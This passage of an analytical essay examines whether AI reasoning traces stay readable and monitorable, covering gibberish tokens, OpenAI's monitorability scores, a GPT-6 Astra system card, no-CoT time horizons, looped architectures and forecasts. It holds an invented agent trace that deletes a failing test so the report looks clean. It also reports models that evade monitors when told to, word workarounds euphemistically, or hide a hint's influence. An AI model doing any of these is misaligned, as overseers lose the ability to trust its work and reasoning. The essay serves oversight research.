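Bronson Schoen's more basic objection is that OpenAI's models handle the user's request and their own hidden notes in separate channels, and could treat the same word differently in each. How o3 reacts to "disclaim" in a request may therefore not show what the word does in its notes. nostalgebraist answers that o3 sometimes starts producing the odd words in its notes while trying to interpret those same words, without making the connection. This is better evidence because it comes from the notes themselves. But people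 can use grammatical rules they can't explain, so a model's failure to explain a word doesn't show that the word is useless to it.

Schoen thinks that long repetitions of the same words almost certainly do nothing, but that some individual uses, as in "disclaim illusions of", clearly have a function. An experiment that averages over all the odd words could therefore find a small effect that comes entirely from a minority of useful ones.

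### How waste can become useful

Meta's report on its Code World Model, *CWM* (2025), describes how garbled text can fade early in reinforcement learning and then return when training reinforces successful attempts that contain it. The problem was worst in software-engineering tasks, where one attempt could involve 128 rounds of tool use and 131,000 tokens. Rewarding one success on such a task reinforces a lot of text, including anything that got in by accident.

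The rewards Meta describes for software engineering, coding and mathematics include no term for length, and Meta did not use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Gibberish can therefore increase without any pressure to save tokens. The increase also counts against the idea that gibberish serves to clear the context, because we would then expect less of it in models with tools. It fits better with the spandrel explanation, that gibberish is a by-product of training. However, training would also have reinforced gibberish that helped the model reach the answer.

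Meta's remedy was to reject any attempt that contained a rare token to which the model had given a very low probability. The cutoff was below 1 in 128,256, the chance of picking that token at random from the vocabulary. Meta reports that this stopped the increase. The rule works because this kind of gibberish consists of improbable tokens. It would probably miss an established habit like o3's "disclaim", because a model that uses a word constantly gives it a high probability.

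The small models in the SPAR study also seemed to ignore their own gibberish, although a strange token occasionally replaced a name or the opening words of a step. Several tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random starting conditions, so chance alone probably didn't select them. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a small model produced no reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even when rewarded for it.

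Models may learn to use text that was useless at first. A commenter on the SPAR study expects this to happen with gibberish if training continues for long enough, because a model that keeps writing it anyway earns more reward by using it occasionally than by never using it. Experiments at different stages of training could then seem to contradict each other. The model would ignore the gibberish in some, use it but manage equally well with ordinary words in others, and perhaps depend on it in a few. 1a3orn describes a similar sequence, in which odd tokens begin as by-products that serve no purpose, then help to clear the context, and finally become part of the model's reasoning.

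If this is right, the effect of a length penalty depends on when developers apply it. Early in training, it could remove unreadable text that the model doesn't yet rely on, with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the model relied on that text, deleting any of it would risk making answers wrong, so the penalty might leave it in place even if plain English would have worked just as well from the start.

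## Shorter reasoning that stays readable but says less

Most of the dispute is about how the text of a reasoning trace will change. But a model can also save tokens by writing down less of its reasoning and keeping the rest in ordinary English. People on both sides mention this possibility, but few make it central. Measurements of OpenAI's recent models mostly show this kind of shortening.

### Why a stronger model writes fewer steps

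Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of thinking in a single pass through its layers, a limit researchers call its depth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models have around 100 layers. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 operations, each of which needs one layer and depends on the result before it. A 100-layer model then needs at least ten passes, and it has to write down its intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalize this argument with "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

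A stronger model may need to write less because it has more layers or has learned to do more with each one. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't write out a sum of eight sevens. OpenAI also points out that a larger model spends more computation on each token, so it can do more of its reasoning inside the network. A larger model might therefore be harder to monitor than a smaller one that performs equally well.

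A length penalty rewards a model for using this ability. In the earlier example based on Lee and colleagues' token thresholds, three questions needed at least 20, 50 and 200 tokens, an average of 90. If a stronger model needs only 0, 15 and 60, the penalty can push the average down to 25 without reducing accuracy. The model can reach that average without using denser language, but a monitor would have no reasoning to read on the first question.

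A few missing sentences can matter a lot. Here is another invented trace from the coding agent with the failing test:

> The test fails because of a rounding error. Fixing it properly means changing three files. Removing the test would also make the report show no failures, and nobody checks anything else, so I'll remove it.

A stronger model might weigh the same options without writing them down:

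> The test fails because of a rounding error. I'll update the test file.

Both traces are plain English, but the second could just as well come before an honest correction to the test.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's output. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three types:

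| Type | Set-up | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and measure how it changes the answers | Did the hint influence this answer? |
| Process | The model solves math or physics problems that have only a few known solution routes | Does the output show one of those routes? |
| Outcome-property | The result itself reveals the behavior, as when an impossible coding task passes its tests | Did the model cheat? |

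The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Guessing at random would score 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score does not depend on how often a model cheats, so it allows a fairer comparison between models.

The intervention tests need a correction, because nobody can tell whether a particular answer came from the hint. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

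(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor gets full credit for catching the hint's influence if it flags at least 71% of those answers. If it flags 40%, it scores 0.40 / 0.71, or about 0.57.

Guan and colleagues did not score legibility separately. They reasoned that the monitorability score would fall if odd grammar or strange tokens hid information a monitor needed. A low score can therefore mean that the text is unreadable or that the information is missing, and the only way to tell which is to examine the traces, including their length.

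### Length matters more than odd words

In these tests, longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors given only the trace did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers.

In the comparison between models, those with more readable reasoning did not always score higher on monitorability. On tasks without tools, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best scores for the length of its output, followed by GPT-5. Despite its strange vocabulary, o3 did about as well as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores, although Claude models have a reputation for clear traces. However, the monitors were all OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading traces in a style like their own.

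The researchers also followed two frontier training runs, using early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In both, average monitorability rose at the start of reinforcement learning and then stayed mostly level, except for a large fall in the middle of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max run. These changes largely tracked the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale, but stress that two runs are not much evidence.

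During o3's training, monitorability fell notably on three of the simpler intervention tests, though these declines are not visible in the average. Two of the tests, GPQA and DAFT, consist of multiple-choice questions with a hint attached. Guan and colleagues think scores on these two probably fell because the model was writing less. The third tested whether a monitor could notice the model deliberately underperforming. By the end of training the model had almost stopped doing so, and this fall may be an artifact of the metric.

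A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing much, and it gets no reward for saying that it used the hint. Guan and colleagues write that in principle a length penalty should teach a model to suppress any information it doesn't need for its final answer. Reasoning should therefore become less informative first on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and more tasks fall into that group as models improve.

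OpenAI also tried to make monitorability worse on purpose by rewarding a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The model mostly responded by writing far less. Monitorability kept falling after the length leveled off, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think these words were unlikely to be a hidden code.

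The finding that a smaller model is easier to monitor when it reasons for longer comes from a series of OpenAI models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to 100. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Token prices can therefore reduce monitorability without any change in training. When customers choose a lower reasoning effort setting to save money, the model produces less text to monitor. OpenAI found that follow-up questions could recover some of the missing information. After the model had answered, the researchers asked it a question, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor its reasoning about that question. This helped most at low effort, and the reasoning helped more than the model's answers to the follow-up questions. A developer could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious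 cases, to avoid paying for the extra tokens every time.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from an expanded version of the same tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI ran the models at several levels of effort and compared them at similar lengths.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Only the trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
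| Only actions and answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the first gap to Astra's shorter, less informative traces. Astra's traces were also more often empty or nearly empty. The difference between the models was greatest at medium effort, where Astra wrote much less than its predecessor and scored lower on almost every test.

Empty traces alone could cause a large fall in a monitor's score. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 95% of honest ones, for a score of 0.86. If the next model leaves 30% of its traces blank and writes the rest exactly as before, the monitor catches only 63 attempts and its score drops to 0.60, even though the traces the model does write are just as readable.

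Length is not the only reason a readable trace can mislead. In one test that included a patient's own diagnosis among the symptoms, Astra's answers moved toward that diagnosis, but its traces, even long ones, gave medical reasons that looked independent of it. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and somewhat less legible, and says it isn't necessarily deliberate.

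OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. On math problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, a monitor that could see everything and was looking for the math always found it. This is evidence against MattN's idea of a secret code beneath normal prose, at least for reasoning of that length. But when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since been better still at evading them in some tests.

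The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, read some of Astra's raw reasoning and found it more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute could generally understand it but saw more phrases with unclear meaning, some of which would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task. Astra's reasoning is therefore somewhat denser as well as shorter, which partly supports people who expect shorthand, but text that evaluators can generally understand is far from an average of 2 on the legibility scale.

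OpenAI says Astra seems to have less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words. With reasoning switched off, the model can do far more than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI does not mention a length penalty in this explanation, but such a penalty could have shortened the traces once the model had less need to write.

Missing reasoning also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be right, since Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. But some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning traces contain less for the monitor to flag.

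### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers measure this ability with the no-CoT time horizon. They give a model tasks that take people different lengths of time, make it answer immediately, and estimate the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A typical curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^a]

Here p(t) is the success rate, corrected for lucky guesses, on tasks that take a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which p(t) is one half, and a determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

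*Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how this horizon would grow. It estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, with about 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, reports the results of running the same tests on Astra in September 2026.

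Astra's horizon was hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and near-perfect scores do not show where a model would begin to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a = 0.276. The same curve predicts that Astra, without writing anything first, would solve about a third of tasks that take a person 32 hours, which is hard to believe.

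The researchers therefore added ten invented benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The results depend heavily on choices like this:

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Actual short-answer benchmarks only | 2.5 hours |
| Ten invented benchmarks added | 19 minutes (95% interval 8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Benchmarks that Astra saturates removed | 9 minutes |
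| UK AISI, competition math only | 31 minutes |

A commenter objected that the assumption of complete failure did not follow from the fitted curve. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when so many benchmarks are saturated, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as the number puzzle KenKen, where it scored 15%. When they varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Their rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

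AISI's figure comes from a separate test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which may have inflated its result. Redwood Research had earlier estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on math, and that horizons were doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the trend would have reached about 7 minutes by Astra's release. AISI's figure for Astra is more than four times as high, although the two groups may have used different problems.

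If the rough guess is right, Astra passed the forecast for 2028 more than a year early and is already near the one for 2030. The one estimate that falls short of the forecast for 2028 is the median across the 16 individual benchmarks that still gave a usable horizon. That median is only 2 to 3 minutes, hardly different from GPT-5.5's overall figure, but it is probably too low because it leaves out the benchmarks Astra solved almost perfectly.

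The raw scores are clearer evidence that Astra can solve more than GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. Under that condition, Astra solved 92% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract patterns, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. On a test that requires following a chain of references from one item to the next, Astra scored 100%, up from 63% for GPT-5.5. These tasks take several dependent steps, which models previously had to write down. The gain on sudoku was much smaller, from 25% to 31%.

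The researchers also found that meaningless text can help. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition math rose from 77% to about 89%, presumably because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. So part of the benefit of a long trace may come from the number of tokens rather than their content.

These horizons are for short, self-contained tasks. An agent that works for hours still has to read files, run programs and respond to what happens, and a monitor can see those actions. But with a horizon of 30 minutes, the agent could make many of the individual decisions along the way without explaining them in writing.

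### Recurrent depth

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. A normal transformer sends each token through its layers once. A looped one runs some of the layers several times before it produces the next token, so its depth is

depth = layers used once + (layers in the loop × number of passes)

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can repeat a block of layers as often as needed when it answers. The paper presents this as a way to spend more computation on a problem without producing more tokens. Repeating layers increases a model's depth. For example, a model with 100 layers that runs 25 of them four times and the rest once has a depth of 75 + 25 × 4 = 175.

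Cost is a strong reason to build looped models. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) says that they have matched standard models in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Pressure to cut costs could therefore lead developers to choose network designs that move reasoning out of the text, even if they never penalize long traces.

Astra still writes reasoning traces, although Kahn describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not remove the chain of thought. A model that makes more passes through its layers may need fewer written steps, but Raschka expects the same effect from making a model larger.

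Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Within hours, Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* If so, Astra is far from a model that can loop indefinitely. In the earlier example, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would cut the minimum number of passes from ten to five, so the model would still have to write out reasoning on long problems.

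Pachocki's statement isn't enough to determine how much recurrence contributed to the decline. It compares Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, but OpenAI measured the decline against GPT-5.6 Sol. Depth is also an imprecise guide to ability. A modest increase in depth might let a model finish many tasks for which it previously had slightly too few layers, or most of the improvement might come from better training.

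Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. The system card supports him on one narrower point, controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this difference, and fairly confident that its grading did not put significant direct pressure on the traces. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without a trace.

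OpenAI does not make the same claim about the shorter traces or the longer no-CoT horizon. If recurrence helped Astra do more without writing out its reasoning, it could have reduced monitorability even if it had no effect on controllability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from October 2026, takes this possibility seriously, saying that the new design lets a model think for longer before each token and that a sparser chain of thought is harder to understand.

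OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, around the start of October. They had previously raised concerns about keeping models legible. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

To separate the effects of recurrence and capability, OpenAI would have to train looped and ordinary versions of a model to the same performance and compare how much each writes. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Each extra pass through a loop adds depth, so a developer that allowed many passes could build a model that solves much harder problems without written steps than Astra can.

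## The forecasts on record and how they have fared

People on every side of this dispute have made predictions, but few gave a date and hardly any gave a probability. The table lists the main ones and which of the four outcomes each concerns.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: a leading model starts to reason outside text | April 2025 | March 2027 | Reasoning no longer written | Astra does not qualify |
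| 1a3orn: no new language, at least before some kind of superintelligence | 2026 | Open | Drifted or garbled text | Holds, but weakly tested |
| 1a3orn: traces get denser as models improve | 2026 | Open | Human-like shorthand | Supported |
| 1a3orn: OpenAI drops its odd vocabulary | 2026 | "Eventually" | Drifted or garbled text | Mixed |
| Schoen: semantic drift by default, plus compression | 2026 | Open | Drifted text and shorthand | Cannot be scored |
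| *Think Fast*: a no-CoT horizon above 7 minutes | 2026 | 2028 | Reasoning no longer written | Passed early, on most estimates |
| OpenAI: more declines like Astra's would soon reduce confidence in monitoring | September 2026 | "Soon" | Mostly missing reasoning | Condition too vague |
| Zvi Mowshowitz: monitoring of traces is unlikely to last another year | September 2026 | September 2027 | Mostly missing reasoning | Open |

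AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three coauthors. In its account of March 2027, a fictional company lets its model reason by writing notes and also by passing rich internal states from one step to the next, a method called "neuralese" in the scenario. When The Information reported that Astra used looped layers, Thomas Larsen, one of the coauthors, wrote that events were moving faster than the scenario. After Pachocki explained how limited the extra depth was, Larsen called this great news and described the increase as minor. The episode shows that a forecast can seem to come true when outsiders know little about a model's design.

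1a3orn's doubt that models would reason in a new language has held up so far, since nobody has shown that a leading model does. But the same would be true if traces were drifting slowly. The forecast of denser traces has more support, because the UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than its predecessors' and still generally understandable. It also found more phrases with unclear meaning, which is closer to what Schoen expects.

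1a3orn expected OpenAI to remove the odd vocabulary from its models' reasoning because the company gains nothing from it. Schoen reports more polished English in newer GPT-5 models, which would make the prediction partly right, though the two disagree about the likely cause of the change. The prediction has no deadline, so it can't be shown to be wrong.

Schoen predicted drift after studying o3, so o3 can't count as evidence that the prediction was right. A fair test needs a later model whose developer did nothing to keep its traces readable, and no company has said it has one.

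### Forecasts about monitoring

OpenAI's warning in the Astra system card is conditional on "similar" declines in future generations, but OpenAI did not specify how large a decline would count. GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors better in some tests, which may not be enough to meet the condition. OpenAI also said it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. It did not name the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the later release stayed within it.

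Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, thinks monitoring of reasoning traces is unlikely to survive another year if capability gains alone caused Astra's decline and nobody finds a way to improve monitoring. He also predicted, without those conditions, that within a year monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. Continued use would not prove him wrong, because a company could keep reading traces long after they had stopped being reliable.

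An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activations would be at least as good as those that read its reasoning traces. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this could come true because traces had lost nearly all their value. The prediction could therefore prove correct even if oversight had not improved.

Mowshowitz says that, as far as he can tell, nobody predicted a decline as large as Astra's. Korbak and colleagues warned of a decline in 2025 but did not predict its size. Extrapolating from earlier models would also have given the wrong direction for a related measure, how much control models have over what they write in their traces. In March 2026 an OpenAI paper found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, but Korbak reports that Astra's control increased during that training.

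### What the prediction markets measure

Prediction markets are more precise, at least in principle. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, set up several on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. Schulz asks whether developers could one day argue that a model is safe based on reading its traces, and names pressure to shorten those traces as one possible cause of unreadable language.

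Three of these markets, all on Manifold, are relevant here. *By what date will encoded reasoning via linguistic drift be demonstrated* is about when a leading model will reason in a language people can't read. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* is about reasoning outside text. *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* is about reasoning in ordinary words that express concepts human experts can't follow.

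| Market | Date of price | Apparent number of traders | By July 2026 | By January 2027 | By January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language | October 30, 2025 | 2 | 43% | 48% | 79% |
| Neuralese | December 14, 2025 | 7 | 22% | 38% | 87% |
| Alien concepts | May 9, 2026 | 2 | 17% | 24% | 34% |

On the published evidence, the right answer for July 2026 was probably "no" in all three, assuming that no company was already using a neuralese model internally. Such forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. On those answers, the July 2026 prices score 0.185, 0.048 and 0.029, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. However, always forecasting 0% would have scored a perfect 0 so far.

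With so few traders, the prices are weak evidence of what informed people believe. Four days before the new-language price in the table, that Manifold market apparently had one trader, and seven of its nine dates were priced at 50%, probably because nobody had moved them from their starting point.

The rules also leave out semantic drift, the prediction Schoen cares about most. They count linguistic drift only if a model develops "a completely different language", beyond common abbreviations or switching between languages. A trace in which "quiet route" means deleting a test would not count, because it is still English. Schulz's separate market on hidden messages doesn't cover such a trace either, because that market excludes the reuse of words in a constructed language. So semantic drift could become common without either market resolving "yes".

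Schulz also requires that removing the strange language reduce the model's performance. This sensibly excludes useless loops like o3's, but somebody has to run a deletion experiment before the market can resolve "yes". Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, and the results are hard to interpret even with an open one.

Markets on neuralese use different definitions of the word. Manifold's *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?* counts designs like that of Geiping and colleagues if they reach the state of the art. Astra's reported design is similar in that it also repeats some layers. But Schulz's definition requires that an activation can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a token. Astra's loops are apparently too limited for that, so the answer could depend on whether a judge gives more weight to the examples or the definition.

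The probability on Manifold's market *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which covers the period to the end of 2030, was 86% on November 4, 2025, and 70% by February 1, 2026, with about 22 traders. The market's resolution mainly depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking, so a model whose written reasoning had become too hard to follow might count even if its architecture had not changed.

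*13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, explicitly excludes such text from its definition of neuralese, which is reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence. It also cites a prediction market by Fabien Roger on whether early transformative AIs will primarily use text. The market then stood at 47%, and the post's own estimate is slightly higher. Roger's definition allows up to 100,000 heavy serial operations without passing through text, while the post suggests a limit of 10,000. The open model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers with about five such operations each, for a total of about 470. A model twice as deep would perform about 940, so a model that looped through its layers a few times would still be far below both limits.

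A commenter on the post pointed to another market, which put the first public release of a neuralese model in October 2027. None of the main participants in the dispute seems to have bet publicly on legibility. The nearest thing to a bet is that Jose and a commenter made opposing predictions about retraining models without their illegible text.

### Explanations that fit any result

nostalgebraist complains that Schoen's view does not rule anything out, and uses R1 as the example. Schoen first cited Jose's finding that R1's traces were illegible as evidence of drift. When nostalgebraist replied that R1 was usually readable, Schoen said that DeepSeek had trained it to be. R1 therefore seemed to support Schoen's view if its traces were garbled, and to be irrelevant if they were not.

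The same explanation could be given for any readable trace from a company that doesn't disclose its methods. If the evidence is too messy to support either view, nostalgebraist argues, both sides should stop citing particular models as support.

Schoen asked 1a3orn a matching question: what would you expect to see if you were wrong? If OpenAI's strange traces come from faulty training, and readable traces show that a company has fixed the fault, then no result could count against 1a3orn's view either. Schoen added that observing a problem is very different from believing that better training would remove it. 1a3orn had already asked for evidence that did not depend on o3 or Jose's study, and had promised to take it into account. Another participant said that even completely illegible OpenAI traces would not show what happens by default without similar results from other companies.

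A small calculation shows how much hidden countermeasures matter. Suppose that, if Schoen is right, traces stay readable 10% of the time without countermeasures and 90% of the time with them. Suppose that the pretraining view predicts readable traces 90% of the time in either case. If nine in ten companies secretly use countermeasures, Schoen's view predicts a readable trace with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

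A readable trace then favors the pretraining view by only 0.90 to 0.82, or about 1.1 to 1. If one company in ten uses countermeasures, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.18, and the same trace favors the pretraining view by 5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people can disagree about whether the same trace is evidence because they disagree about what the company did in training.

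Better disclosure would help with this problem, but there would still be no agreed measure of legibility, and graders' scores have been inconsistent. Most of the relevant traces are also hidden, so forecasters often have to wait for a company to publish the evidence that would resolve their forecasts.

### Turning a vague forecast into a bet

In the discussion of OpenAI's olympiad proofs, one commenter predicted that pressure to save tokens would encourage jargon, which could quickly make a chain of thought unreadable to people. That forecast leaves "quickly", "unreadable" and even the reader undefined. Here is one way to make it scorable:

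| Term | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | The most capable general reasoning model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each offer on December 31, 2027 |
| Tasks | For each model, 200 software and science tasks that it solves at least 80% of the time with a trace and at most 20% without one |
| Token budget | Default effort, with a median trace at most half as long as that of the company's best model a year earlier on the same tasks |
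| Readers | Two specialists at an outside evaluator, with the raw traces, the full context and translations of any foreign language |
| Threshold | An average of 2 or lower on the 0-to-4 legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues |

The forecast comes true if at least one model meets the token budget and its average score falls to the threshold. If no model meets the budget, the forecast is void, because the traces were never under the pressure it concerns. With 200 tasks and a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average would be about 0.07, so an average of 1.8 or 2.2 would be a clear result. The limit on success without a trace excludes tasks that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

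An average could miss semantic drift, so a second bet should cover it. The evaluator would pick 50 words that are unusually common in a model's traces and ask the readers what each one means. The evaluator would then replace each word with the readers' definition and let the model continue. If accuracy fell by at least 5 points more than after similar replacements of ordinary words, the readers probably missed a meaning that the model relied on. The bet comes true if this happens with at least one of the models.

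Nobody in the dispute has offered odds on these terms. The following probabilities are guesses at what each position implies:

| Position | Average of 2 or lower | Hidden meanings in common words |
|---|---|---|
| Cost pressure produces unreadable shorthand | 35% | 60% |
| Drift happens by default | 15% | 75% |
| Pretraining keeps traces in human language | 3% | 15% |
| Training data and company policy decide | 8% | 30% |

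If every average stayed above 2, the Brier scores on the legibility bet would be 0.12, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.006, from top to bottom. That would count somewhat against the cost-pressure view but hardly separate the other three. If one model fell to 2 or lower, the pretraining view would do worst, with a score of 0.94. The bet on hidden meanings separates drift from pretraining much better. People who think company policy decides the outcome should also bet on a large gap between the companies' averages. People who expect models to write less of their reasoning should bet that few tasks will still require a trace.

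A "yes" on legibility would not show that the length penalty was responsible. To test that, the developer would have to train two smaller copies of the model, one with the penalty and one without, and the evaluator would compare their scores. Schoen's prediction applies only to models trained without countermeasures, so each company should state, before anyone reads the traces, whether it rewarded readability, filtered earlier traces or let graders see the reasoning. The evaluator should also check the training records, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed traces to graders by accident.
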